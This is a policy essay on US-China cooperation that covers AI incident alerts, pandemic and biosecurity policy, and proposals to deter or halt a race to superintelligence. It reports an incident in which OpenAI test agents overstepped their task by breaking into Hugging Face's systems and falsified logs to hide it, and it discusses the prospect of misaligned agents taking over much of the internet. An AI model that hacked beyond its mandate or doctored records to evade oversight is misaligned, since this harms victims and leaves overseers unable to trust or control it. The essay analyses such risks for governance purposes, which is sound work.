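The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how hard it would be to send a useful alert in time. Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models, including many from Chinese developers. Between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its AI agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

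Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. By then, nine days had passed since the attack began. The incident channel did not exist yet.

| Date | State of knowledge | What Washington could have told Beijing |
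|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face is under attack from an unknown source | Probably nothing, because the government might not have heard |
| 16 July | The intrusion is public, but its source is not | That American agencies are investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI suspects its own agents and starts to contain them | That a company's test went wrong, and what signs of the agents to look for |
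| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports | Little that is not already public |

A warning would have been most useful on 20 July, when OpenAI knew roughly what had happened but could not yet be sure where else its agents had been. Chinese companies with similar systems could have used a description of the traces the agents left. But OpenAI had no general duty to tell the federal government, and California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have passed until 4 August. It is also doubtful that the state's definition of a critical incident would have covered the case, because nobody was injured.

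Beijing needed to know when the attack had happened, what traces to look for, whether the agents were still active and whether a government had sent them. Washington could have sent a useful alert without revealing which model was involved, how capable it was, what the test was measuring or which flaws the agents had found. Under Chan's threshold, Beijing might have received no alert, because the damage was limited and the victim was American.

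The danger would have been much greater if the agents had broken into a Chinese company. Under China's reporting rules, Beijing would have learned within hours that hundreds of coordinated attackers were operating from American computers, but the explanation would have taken nine days to arrive. Before then, Chinese officials could have asked whether the US government was behind the attack, and American officials could truthfully have said that they knew nothing. Beijing would have had little reason to believe them, because a government that was spying would say the same.

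The channel should carry questions as well as alerts, and an honest "we do not know yet" should be an acceptable answer. But if the United States always denied responsibility when it was innocent, its silence at other times would reveal its spying operations. Both countries run such operations all the time, so each may prefer not to answer questions about any attack. They could reduce this problem by promising only to investigate and to report accidents by companies, and by saying nothing about their intelligence agencies.

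Speed would have to come mostly from the developers, because no agreement between governments can make up for a developer that does not know what its agents are doing. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to recognise its own agents. A company that kept records its agents could not alter, and compared them with every report of a large intrusion, might recognise its agents in hours.

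### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, as wanting the dialogue to lead eventually to safety agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American systems. He also thinks the small results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, and would be reluctant to accept limits before it does. For now, he sees the talks as a confidence-building measure that can help each government understand the risks. Triolo would not go as far as McGuire, but would still have the two governments define red lines for hacking, biological weapons, military escalation and the theft of models.

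MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now. They want technical experts from the two countries to talk regularly without bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what it does about the results, and would then decide its own policy. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls such steps "parallel". Neither country would adopt a safety measure only because the other had promised to do the same.

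This approach suits measures that a country would want whatever its rival did, such as better security for its own laboratories. It does not help much with measures worth taking only if both countries take them, which is the problem in most models of technology races. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releases could come later, after the experts have built some trust. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, and it depends on how soon such limits become necessary, which nobody knows.

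Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest step is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do within its own system to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for others.

Scholars in China have tended to be more ambitious. In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who works in China, proposes that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would address the causes of incidents, whereas an alert comes only after one has happened. Several of China's best-known scientists also take loss of control seriously. In 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar who advises the Chinese government, co-wrote an article in *Science*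 with others that called for much stronger oversight of advanced AI. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, defended China's approach to openness, arguing that open-source development lets people everywhere find and repair faults. This helps with ordinary defects but not with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall copies that have already been released.

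### What scientists have agreed

Unofficial contacts on AI continued while the governments were not talking. A track 2 dialogue on AI and security, held by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, has produced a shared glossary of technical terms. The argument over "super intelligence" shows why even this modest result is useful. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023, with the White House's knowledge.

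The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West, among them Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines. They said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- take steps to increase its own power unduly;
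- help people to make weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself;
- mislead its makers about what it can do.

At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to develop ways to verify that developers keep to such limits.

The statements are not binding. Two years after the Beijing meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into a company without being told to, and whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how serious the harm was. There are some signs of influence in China. A safety framework that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI. That idea could have come from many other sources, though, so the dialogues deserve at most part of the credit. Their clearest achievement may be showing that leading Chinese and Western researchers can describe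 the danger in the same words.

The Singapore Consensus, first published in May 2025, deals with research rather than limits. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from the leading American laboratories and Chinese universities, sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also identified work that competitors can share because it benefits them all. The usual comparison is with aircraft makers, which compete for orders but exchange information about crashes because passengers who are afraid to fly will avoid every airline.

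*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in more detail, considering whether joint work on a topic would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds two areas suitable for cooperation. One is verification, such as methods of proving how much computing power a training run used. The other is shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for tests or incident reports. Work in these areas can show a rival how to check or describe a system but reveals very little about how to build one.

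For the official dialogue, this leads to much the same advice as the nuclear exchanges did, which is to start with procedures for reporting accidents and running tests, and to keep sensitive test questions secret. It is harder to decide whether to share methods of confining an agent during a test. They reveal little about the agent, and both countries have an obvious need for them after July 2026, but a developer with better confinement may feel free to test more dangerous agents. The experts could begin with failures that companies have already made public, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, because discussing those reveals the least.

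## Biological research and pandemic risk

The AI talks deal partly with the danger that terrorists could use a model to make a biological weapon. But a pandemic could also start with a laboratory accident, and a virus that escaped in either country could reach the other within days. American and Chinese scientists worked together on infectious disease for decades. Since the late 2010s their governments have cut back most of that work, and a trade dispute over biotechnology has given them new reasons to keep their scientists apart.

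### Accidents, altered viruses and AI

Laboratories have leaked pathogens many times. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The outbreak infected nine people and killed the mother of one of the researchers. Ten years later the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. Many virologists think a flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was so similar to strains from about 1950.

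Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. In 2011, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters say this work shows which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Critics reply that an altered virus could escape, or that a published method could help a terrorist.

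AI could reduce the skill needed to make a pathogen in two ways. Chatbots can explain laboratory procedures, and specialised design tools can propose new proteins or whole genomes. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, novices with access to chatbots did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks than those who used only the internet. A later analysis, summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. This is not very reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can give novices hands-on skill, and newer models may already give better advice. The design tools are more advanced. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and that some of them worked, although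 skilled people still had to build and test them.

### Disease surveillance before 2020

China hid the first SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003, and the disease spread to about 30 countries and killed nearly 800 people. Afterwards China wanted foreign expertise to rebuild its disease control, and the United States wanted early warning of the next outbreak. CDC staff in Beijing helped train Chinese epidemiologists. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in 2013, China published its genetic sequence on the day it announced the first cases, and the CDC had a live sample less than two weeks later.

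Both governments had already weakened this cooperation in the years before COVID-19. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 since Trump took office in 2017.

By early January 2020, several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus, but the government had not released the results. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, published the sequence on 11 January without permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The American company Moderna used the sequence to design its vaccine within days.

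### What is known about the origin of COVID-19

Doctors identified the first known cases of Covid-19 in Wuhan in December 2019. Many early patients had links to a market that sold live wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. The virus could have passed to people from an infected animal, or a researcher could have caught it while collecting or studying samples.

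In a declassified report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2023), which coordinates the American spy agencies, found no indication that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had held SARS-CoV-2 or a close relative before the pandemic. The nearest virus it was known to have was 96.2 per cent similar, a difference of more than 1,100 letters in a genome of about 30,000. A direct ancestor would need to be more than 99 per cent similar. But some of the institute's researchers had probably taken inadequate precautions, and as late as January 2019 they were working with SARS-like viruses at the second-lowest of four safety levels. An accident was possible, but investigators have found neither a specific incident nor the virus that would have escaped.

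| Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| US Energy Department | Laboratory incident | Low |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Research-related incident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed US agencies | Infected animal | Low in 2021, current level not public |
| WHO's scientific advisers, June 2025 | Infected animal | No formal level, and all hypotheses remain open |

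The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the January 2025 memo containing the CIA's judgement through a lawsuit, and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. News reports at the time said that new intelligence had not prompted the CIA's change of view. Hart (2026), in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes lines on confidence that officials had previously blacked out. In American intelligence reports, low confidence generally means that the information is scant or fragmentary, so counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to estimate the probability of a laboratory origin. None of the agencies thinks China developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all think nobody genetically engineered it.

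The World Health Organization's advisory group studied the origin of COVID-19 for more than three years and concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin (WHO 2025). The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan, and information about safety at the city's laboratories, but China had not provided them. Twenty-three of the group's original members later wrote in *Nature* that there could be no certainty without more data (excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center, *COVID's origins*).

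China's refusal is weak evidence for either explanation. A government that knew of a laboratory leak would refuse, but so might one that was embarrassed by its wildlife trade or disliked foreign investigators.

Both governments now treat the origin of COVID-19 as a matter of blame. The Trump White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the truth, and in June 2026 the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said supported it. Çebi Demir's *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified them and that the intelligence agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion. China's foreign ministry calls a leak "extremely unlikely", according to Al Jazeera's *CIA says ‘more likely’ COVID-19 originated from a lab*, and a Chinese government paper of April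 2025 suggested that the virus might have appeared first in the United States. Asking China for laboratory records now also means asking it for evidence that could be used against it. The two governments could still act without settling the dispute, because either a natural or a laboratory origin would be a reason to control the live-animal trade and make laboratories safer.

### The narrower science agreement

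Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science and technology agreement in 1979. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits it with major breakthroughs in health and with encouraging universities to work together. In one joint project in the 1990s, researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China and found that folic acid pills greatly reduced serious defects of the brain and spine.

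After more than a year of negotiation, the two governments renewed the agreement on 13 December 2024 for five years, backdated to August. It now covers only basic research. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that it explicitly excludes critical and emerging technologies, and *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024) lists influenza data collection among the subjects that remain. The US government counts biotechnology as a critical technology, so American and Chinese officials can share data on which flu strains are spreading but probably could not use the agreement for joint work on how to engineer viruses safely.

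A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that the United States still had "significant concerns" about China's national science strategies. China wanted to keep the US-China Science and Technology Agreement as a sign that cooperation was normal. In *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (China IPR, 2025), a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law regrets that the agreement no longer protects private-sector work, but considers a narrow agreement better than none. The revised agreement lets the two countries exchange influenza data but does not guarantee that either will send any.

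### Ending American money for dangerous research

Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". The order defines such research as work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new species, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

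The permanent policy was due in September 2025, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). It bans federal funding for such research at home as well. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), it also forbids collaborating with "foreign entities of concern" on covered research and sets up an independent board to review risky proposals from all agencies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI's uses in biology but have not banned its use in hazardous projects.

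The ban seems to be motivated mainly by safety, because it also applies to American laboratories. Some infectious-disease experts think the ban may reduce safety by stopping research that would help the country prepare for an outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

The ban on funding research in China will probably have little effect on what Chinese laboratories do. The US National Institutes of Health gave the Wuhan institute only about $600,000 for bat coronavirus research between 2014 and 2019, and China can easily replace that. Ending the grants also ends any right to ask how the scientists spent the money, but that right had limited use, since the institute did not supply its laboratory notebooks when American officials asked for them after the pandemic began.

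Each government's fear that the other is developing biological weapons is harder to remove because defensive research can look the same as offensive research. ODNI found that the Wuhan institute had worked with the Chinese military on vaccines and on early warning of disease. An army needs both kinds of work to protect its soldiers, but it would also need a vaccine if it planned to release a virus.

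### Biotechnology as an industry to protect

The BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, restricts federal agencies from buying from certain Chinese biotechnology companies or paying contractors who use them. A failed 2024 bill named five companies, including the gene-sequencing firm BGI and the drug contractor WuXi AppTec. According to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026), the final law names none and requires the White House budget office to compile a list by 18 December 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech*, the restrictions might not apply until the summer of 2028, and many existing contracts will have five more years.

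A company can be added to the budget office's list if it is on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec in June 2026 with a one-sentence justification, and customers cancelled contracts within weeks. In August a judge blocked the listing. National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026) says officials had misread a figure of 5.32 per cent as a state aviation fund's stake in the company, when the real stake was about 0.001 per cent. The case shows how much commercial damage a weak security claim can do, though the budget office can still name WuXi AppTec by another route.

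In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed banning many American investments in Chinese biotechnology, a week after China proposed limits on transferring ownership of some Chinese biotechnology. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026) notes that the American proposal could cover conventional drugs as well as advanced biology. Both governments exempted ordinary licensing deals, which drug companies in both countries want. The Trump administration also barred imports from BGI that month over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denies, according to Boston 25 News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*.

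The motives in the table are inferences from what each measure covers and how officials explained it.

| American measure | Safety | Fear of weapons or military work | Commercial rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower science agreement | Minor | Moderate | Strong |
| Limits on dangerous research | Main motive | Moderate | Minor |
| BIOSECURE Act | None evident | Main stated motive | Strong |
| Proposed investment ban | None evident | Stated in general terms | Strong |
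| Import ban on BGI | None, because the stated reason is forced labour | None stated | Possible |

American dependence on Chinese factories is also a security problem, because a country that cannot make its own medicines would be vulnerable in a pandemic or a war. But ending that dependence quickly could cause the shortages it is meant to prevent. BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals* quotes the Treasury's admission that restrictions could lead to "significant public health risks". The trade measures also do not improve laboratory safety in either country.

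### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows research for peaceful and protective purposes, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its military plants in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade.

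Verification is difficult because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. A few vials of a pathogen are enough to start production, so inspectors cannot count stockpiles the way they count missiles. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

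In its yearly arms control compliance reports, the US State Department says that China has not shown it ended an old biological weapons programme, and that Chinese military institutes do research that could be used for weapons. China denies this. It has demanded explanations of American military research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and in 2022 it backed Russia's claims about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither country has published evidence that settles its accusations, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not let either send inspectors to the other.

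China calls for a binding system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and blames the United States for blocking one. China gives up little by taking this position while the United States remains opposed, as with its votes for UN resolutions on military AI. Trump gave China a chance to prove its sincerity in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work. Software could look for suspicious patterns in purchases or publications, but inspectors would still have to visit facilities in person.

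### How companies screen DNA orders

Scientists can build some viruses from pieces of synthetic DNA, which they order by post from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders typically works as follows:

1. The customer sends the sequence as a text file, with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Staff check that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA.
3. Software compares stretches of the sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins.
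4. If a stretch matches, a biologist judges whether it is dangerous or also occurs in harmless organisms.
5. The company makes the DNA, asks for more information, or refuses the order and alerts the authorities.

A 50-letter stretch of DNA has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, so a perfect match is almost never a coincidence. But many dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives, so the software alone can't determine whether a match is dangerous.

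AI also makes screening harder. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that existing screening software missed many of them. Before reporting this, the team helped the software's makers improve it, and the new versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. On 13 October 2026 the American standard also began to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble a listed pathogen. Less than two weeks earlier, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised companies. In November *Science* reported on new federal rules for ordering DNA. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security News Wire.

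American rules on DNA screening have worked mainly through purchasing requirements. Under Trump's 2025 order, federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA from companies that follow the government's screening framework, but this requirement does not cover private buyers. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register certain listed equipment and biological materials so that officials can trace them, but the law itself does not require DNA companies to screen. Some Chinese companies do so voluntarily. GenScript, for example, belongs to an international industry group whose members agree to screen both customers and sequences.

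Screening of DNA orders has lasted because both companies and governments want it. No company wants to supply a terrorist, and a careful company loses orders to less careful competitors unless they all follow the same standard. Trade restrictions could weaken that arrangement. If federally funded American scientists can no longer buy from Chinese companies, those companies will have less reason to meet American standards but will still sell DNA to the rest of the world.

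### What scientists kept going

In 2021, scientists from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global network of science academies completed the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles for codes of conduct in biology. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider how others could misuse their work, train students in biosecurity, and weigh risks before publishing. China had promoted the idea at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention since the mid-2010s. The network of academies endorsed the guidelines, but the convention's members have not formally adopted them, and nobody has measured whether they change laboratory practice.

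On 12 December 2024, the day before the two governments signed their narrower science agreement, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about "mirror life". All known life uses molecules with a particular handedness, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The signatories included Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who had worked on the guidelines, and others based in China and the United States. Some of them had previously hoped to create such an organism, but the group recommended that nobody do so, which they thought was at least a decade away from being possible.

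CNAS considers US-China government cooperation on bioethics unlikely, but notes that scientists have traditionally shaped the field's norms more than states have. That helps explain why the guidelines and the mirror-life warning were possible while official contacts shrank. Neither required China to hand over samples or notebooks, and neither could help prove who was to blame for COVID-19. The joint surveillance work did more to protect people, but it depended on samples and access that both governments came to see as dangerous to give.

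The mirror-life warning was also unusually easy to support because no company was selling mirror bacteria. The same scientists would find it much harder to agree on limits for AI protein-design tools, which drug makers in both countries already use.

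## Proposals to deter or halt a race to superintelligence

Governments would find it much harder to agree on limiting superintelligence than on limiting mirror bacteria, because rich companies openly want to build superintelligence and the American president treats AI as a contest to win. Researchers and company leaders have suggested threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, banning them by treaty, or slowing development without stopping it. All of these plans would require each government to know roughly what the other country's developers are doing.

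### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China can deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which either superpower would be destroyed in return if it launched a nuclear attack.

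The first premise is that neither government could tolerate a rival project close to superintelligence. The United States could dominate China if it built such a system and kept control of it. If it lost control, Chinese people might die along with everyone else. Beijing would have reason to stop the project either way, and Washington would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese one.

The second premise is that stopping a project is fairly easy. Spies could read a company's internal messages through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Insiders could corrupt the training data, and hackers could make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, so the victim might not notice the sabotage. If covert sabotage failed, a government could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, and finally fire missiles at the data centre, although Hendrycks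 and his co-authors think missiles are probably unnecessary.

The third premise is that no one can protect a project well enough. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still gain access to it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

If all three premises hold, neither government should start a project that it expects to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this stand-off already exists by default but has to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable to retaliation. The AI equivalent would be a promise not to fortify data centres. The two governments could also put large data centres far from cities, explain which projects they consider dangerous, and use the threat of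 sabotage to obtain inspections. The stand-off is meant to buy time for such arrangements, not to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, see one clear attraction in mutual deterrence, because it slows both countries down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

### When would a government strike?

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation for an attack that no one could overlook. MAIM requires a government to act before any attack, against a project it thinks will become dangerous. This resembles Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 more than the Cold War stand-off.

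*Superintelligence Strategy* says the greatest danger is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, and distinguishes this from AI that helps human researchers. The red line is hard to see because a company can move gradually from assisted to autonomous research in the same building with the same chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was starting to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs. China has not publicly said that this is close to the red line. It may have secretly sabotaged American training runs, but sabotage cannot deter anyone if nobody notices it.

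*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. It lists three precedents for sabotage: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These attacks had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. North Korea obtained warheads and long-range missiles. None of the three targets could have retaliated on the scale that China or the United States could.

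AI projects may also recover faster than centrifuge plants. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if they notice an attack quickly, they can restore the last good copy and lose only hours or days of work. Damage to a power station would delay them for longer, but a developer could spread training across several sites, so that a saboteur would have to find and disable most of them.

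Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if developers get much better at keeping out hackers and spies, perhaps with AI's help, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. An American missile aimed at a data centre in Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, whose officers could not be sure what kind of warhead it carried. Chinese leaders might also doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over a training run, and so continue the run.

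MAIM also suits the country that is behind, because it offers a way to stop the one that is ahead. The United States would have to accept that China may wreck its best laboratories, which no American president is likely to say in public. The theory is more convincing as a warning that a crash programme to build superintelligence could provoke an attack, whether or not the programme was about to succeed. A frightened government might try sabotage even if it is too unreliable to work as a deterrent.

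### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that make AI dangerous, and because nobody could check who was complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) try to answer the second objection with a draft treaty that includes detailed checks on compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban superintelligence until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades.

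The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
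| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of models that existed before the treaty | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> |

These limits are low enough that the treaty would stop anyone from repeating the training run for V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek completed in 2024 using about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

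Scher and colleagues set the limits so low because developers keep finding more efficient methods. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could keep track of it through interviews and intelligence work.

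An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, track chips and adjust the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

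Enforcement would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The treaty therefore ultimately relies on something like the threat in MAIM, but everyone would know in advance what was prohibited.

Since no government is ready to sign, the drafters also propose a staged path that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and ends with the full treaty. The AI incident channel belongs near the start. Governments could also phase in monitoring of data centres, covering those with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. Scher and colleagues admit that a slower start would give cheats more time to hide chips.

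### Would either government sign?

The drafters concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost companies and investors money, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that a government could abuse. They think these drawbacks are justified because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. Most disagreement about the treaty comes from different estimates of that risk. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that safety research will solve the problem in time, would find the sacrifices absurd.

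A freeze might benefit China by stopping American companies from using their better chips to pull further ahead. But China would have to let American inspectors approve training runs on its soil and open its largest data centres to monitoring. Each government would have a veto on the Executive Council, which approves surprise inspections, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft also lets each country's intelligence agencies do their own checking, which would make the veto less useful to a government that was cheating.

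The US Constitution is a further obstacle, because it requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the US government, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that this makes a treaty a non-starter. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people. In their example, 93 million people lose electricity for a month and two million die. They want the United States to prepare ways to verify and enforce a deal before then, because the technology to confirm that China had stopped is not ready.

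An AI disaster could change minds, as Mythos did on a smaller scale when it revived the AI talks. But it might also leave the two governments arguing about whose fault it was, as COVID-19 did after killing millions of people. That would be more likely if the AI system came from one country and most of the victims lived in the other.

### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington identifies three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

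Amodei's essay of 12 September gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

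Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes Amodei's condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

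In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He called for American laws that would include "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves, and for safety talks with China alongside continued export controls.

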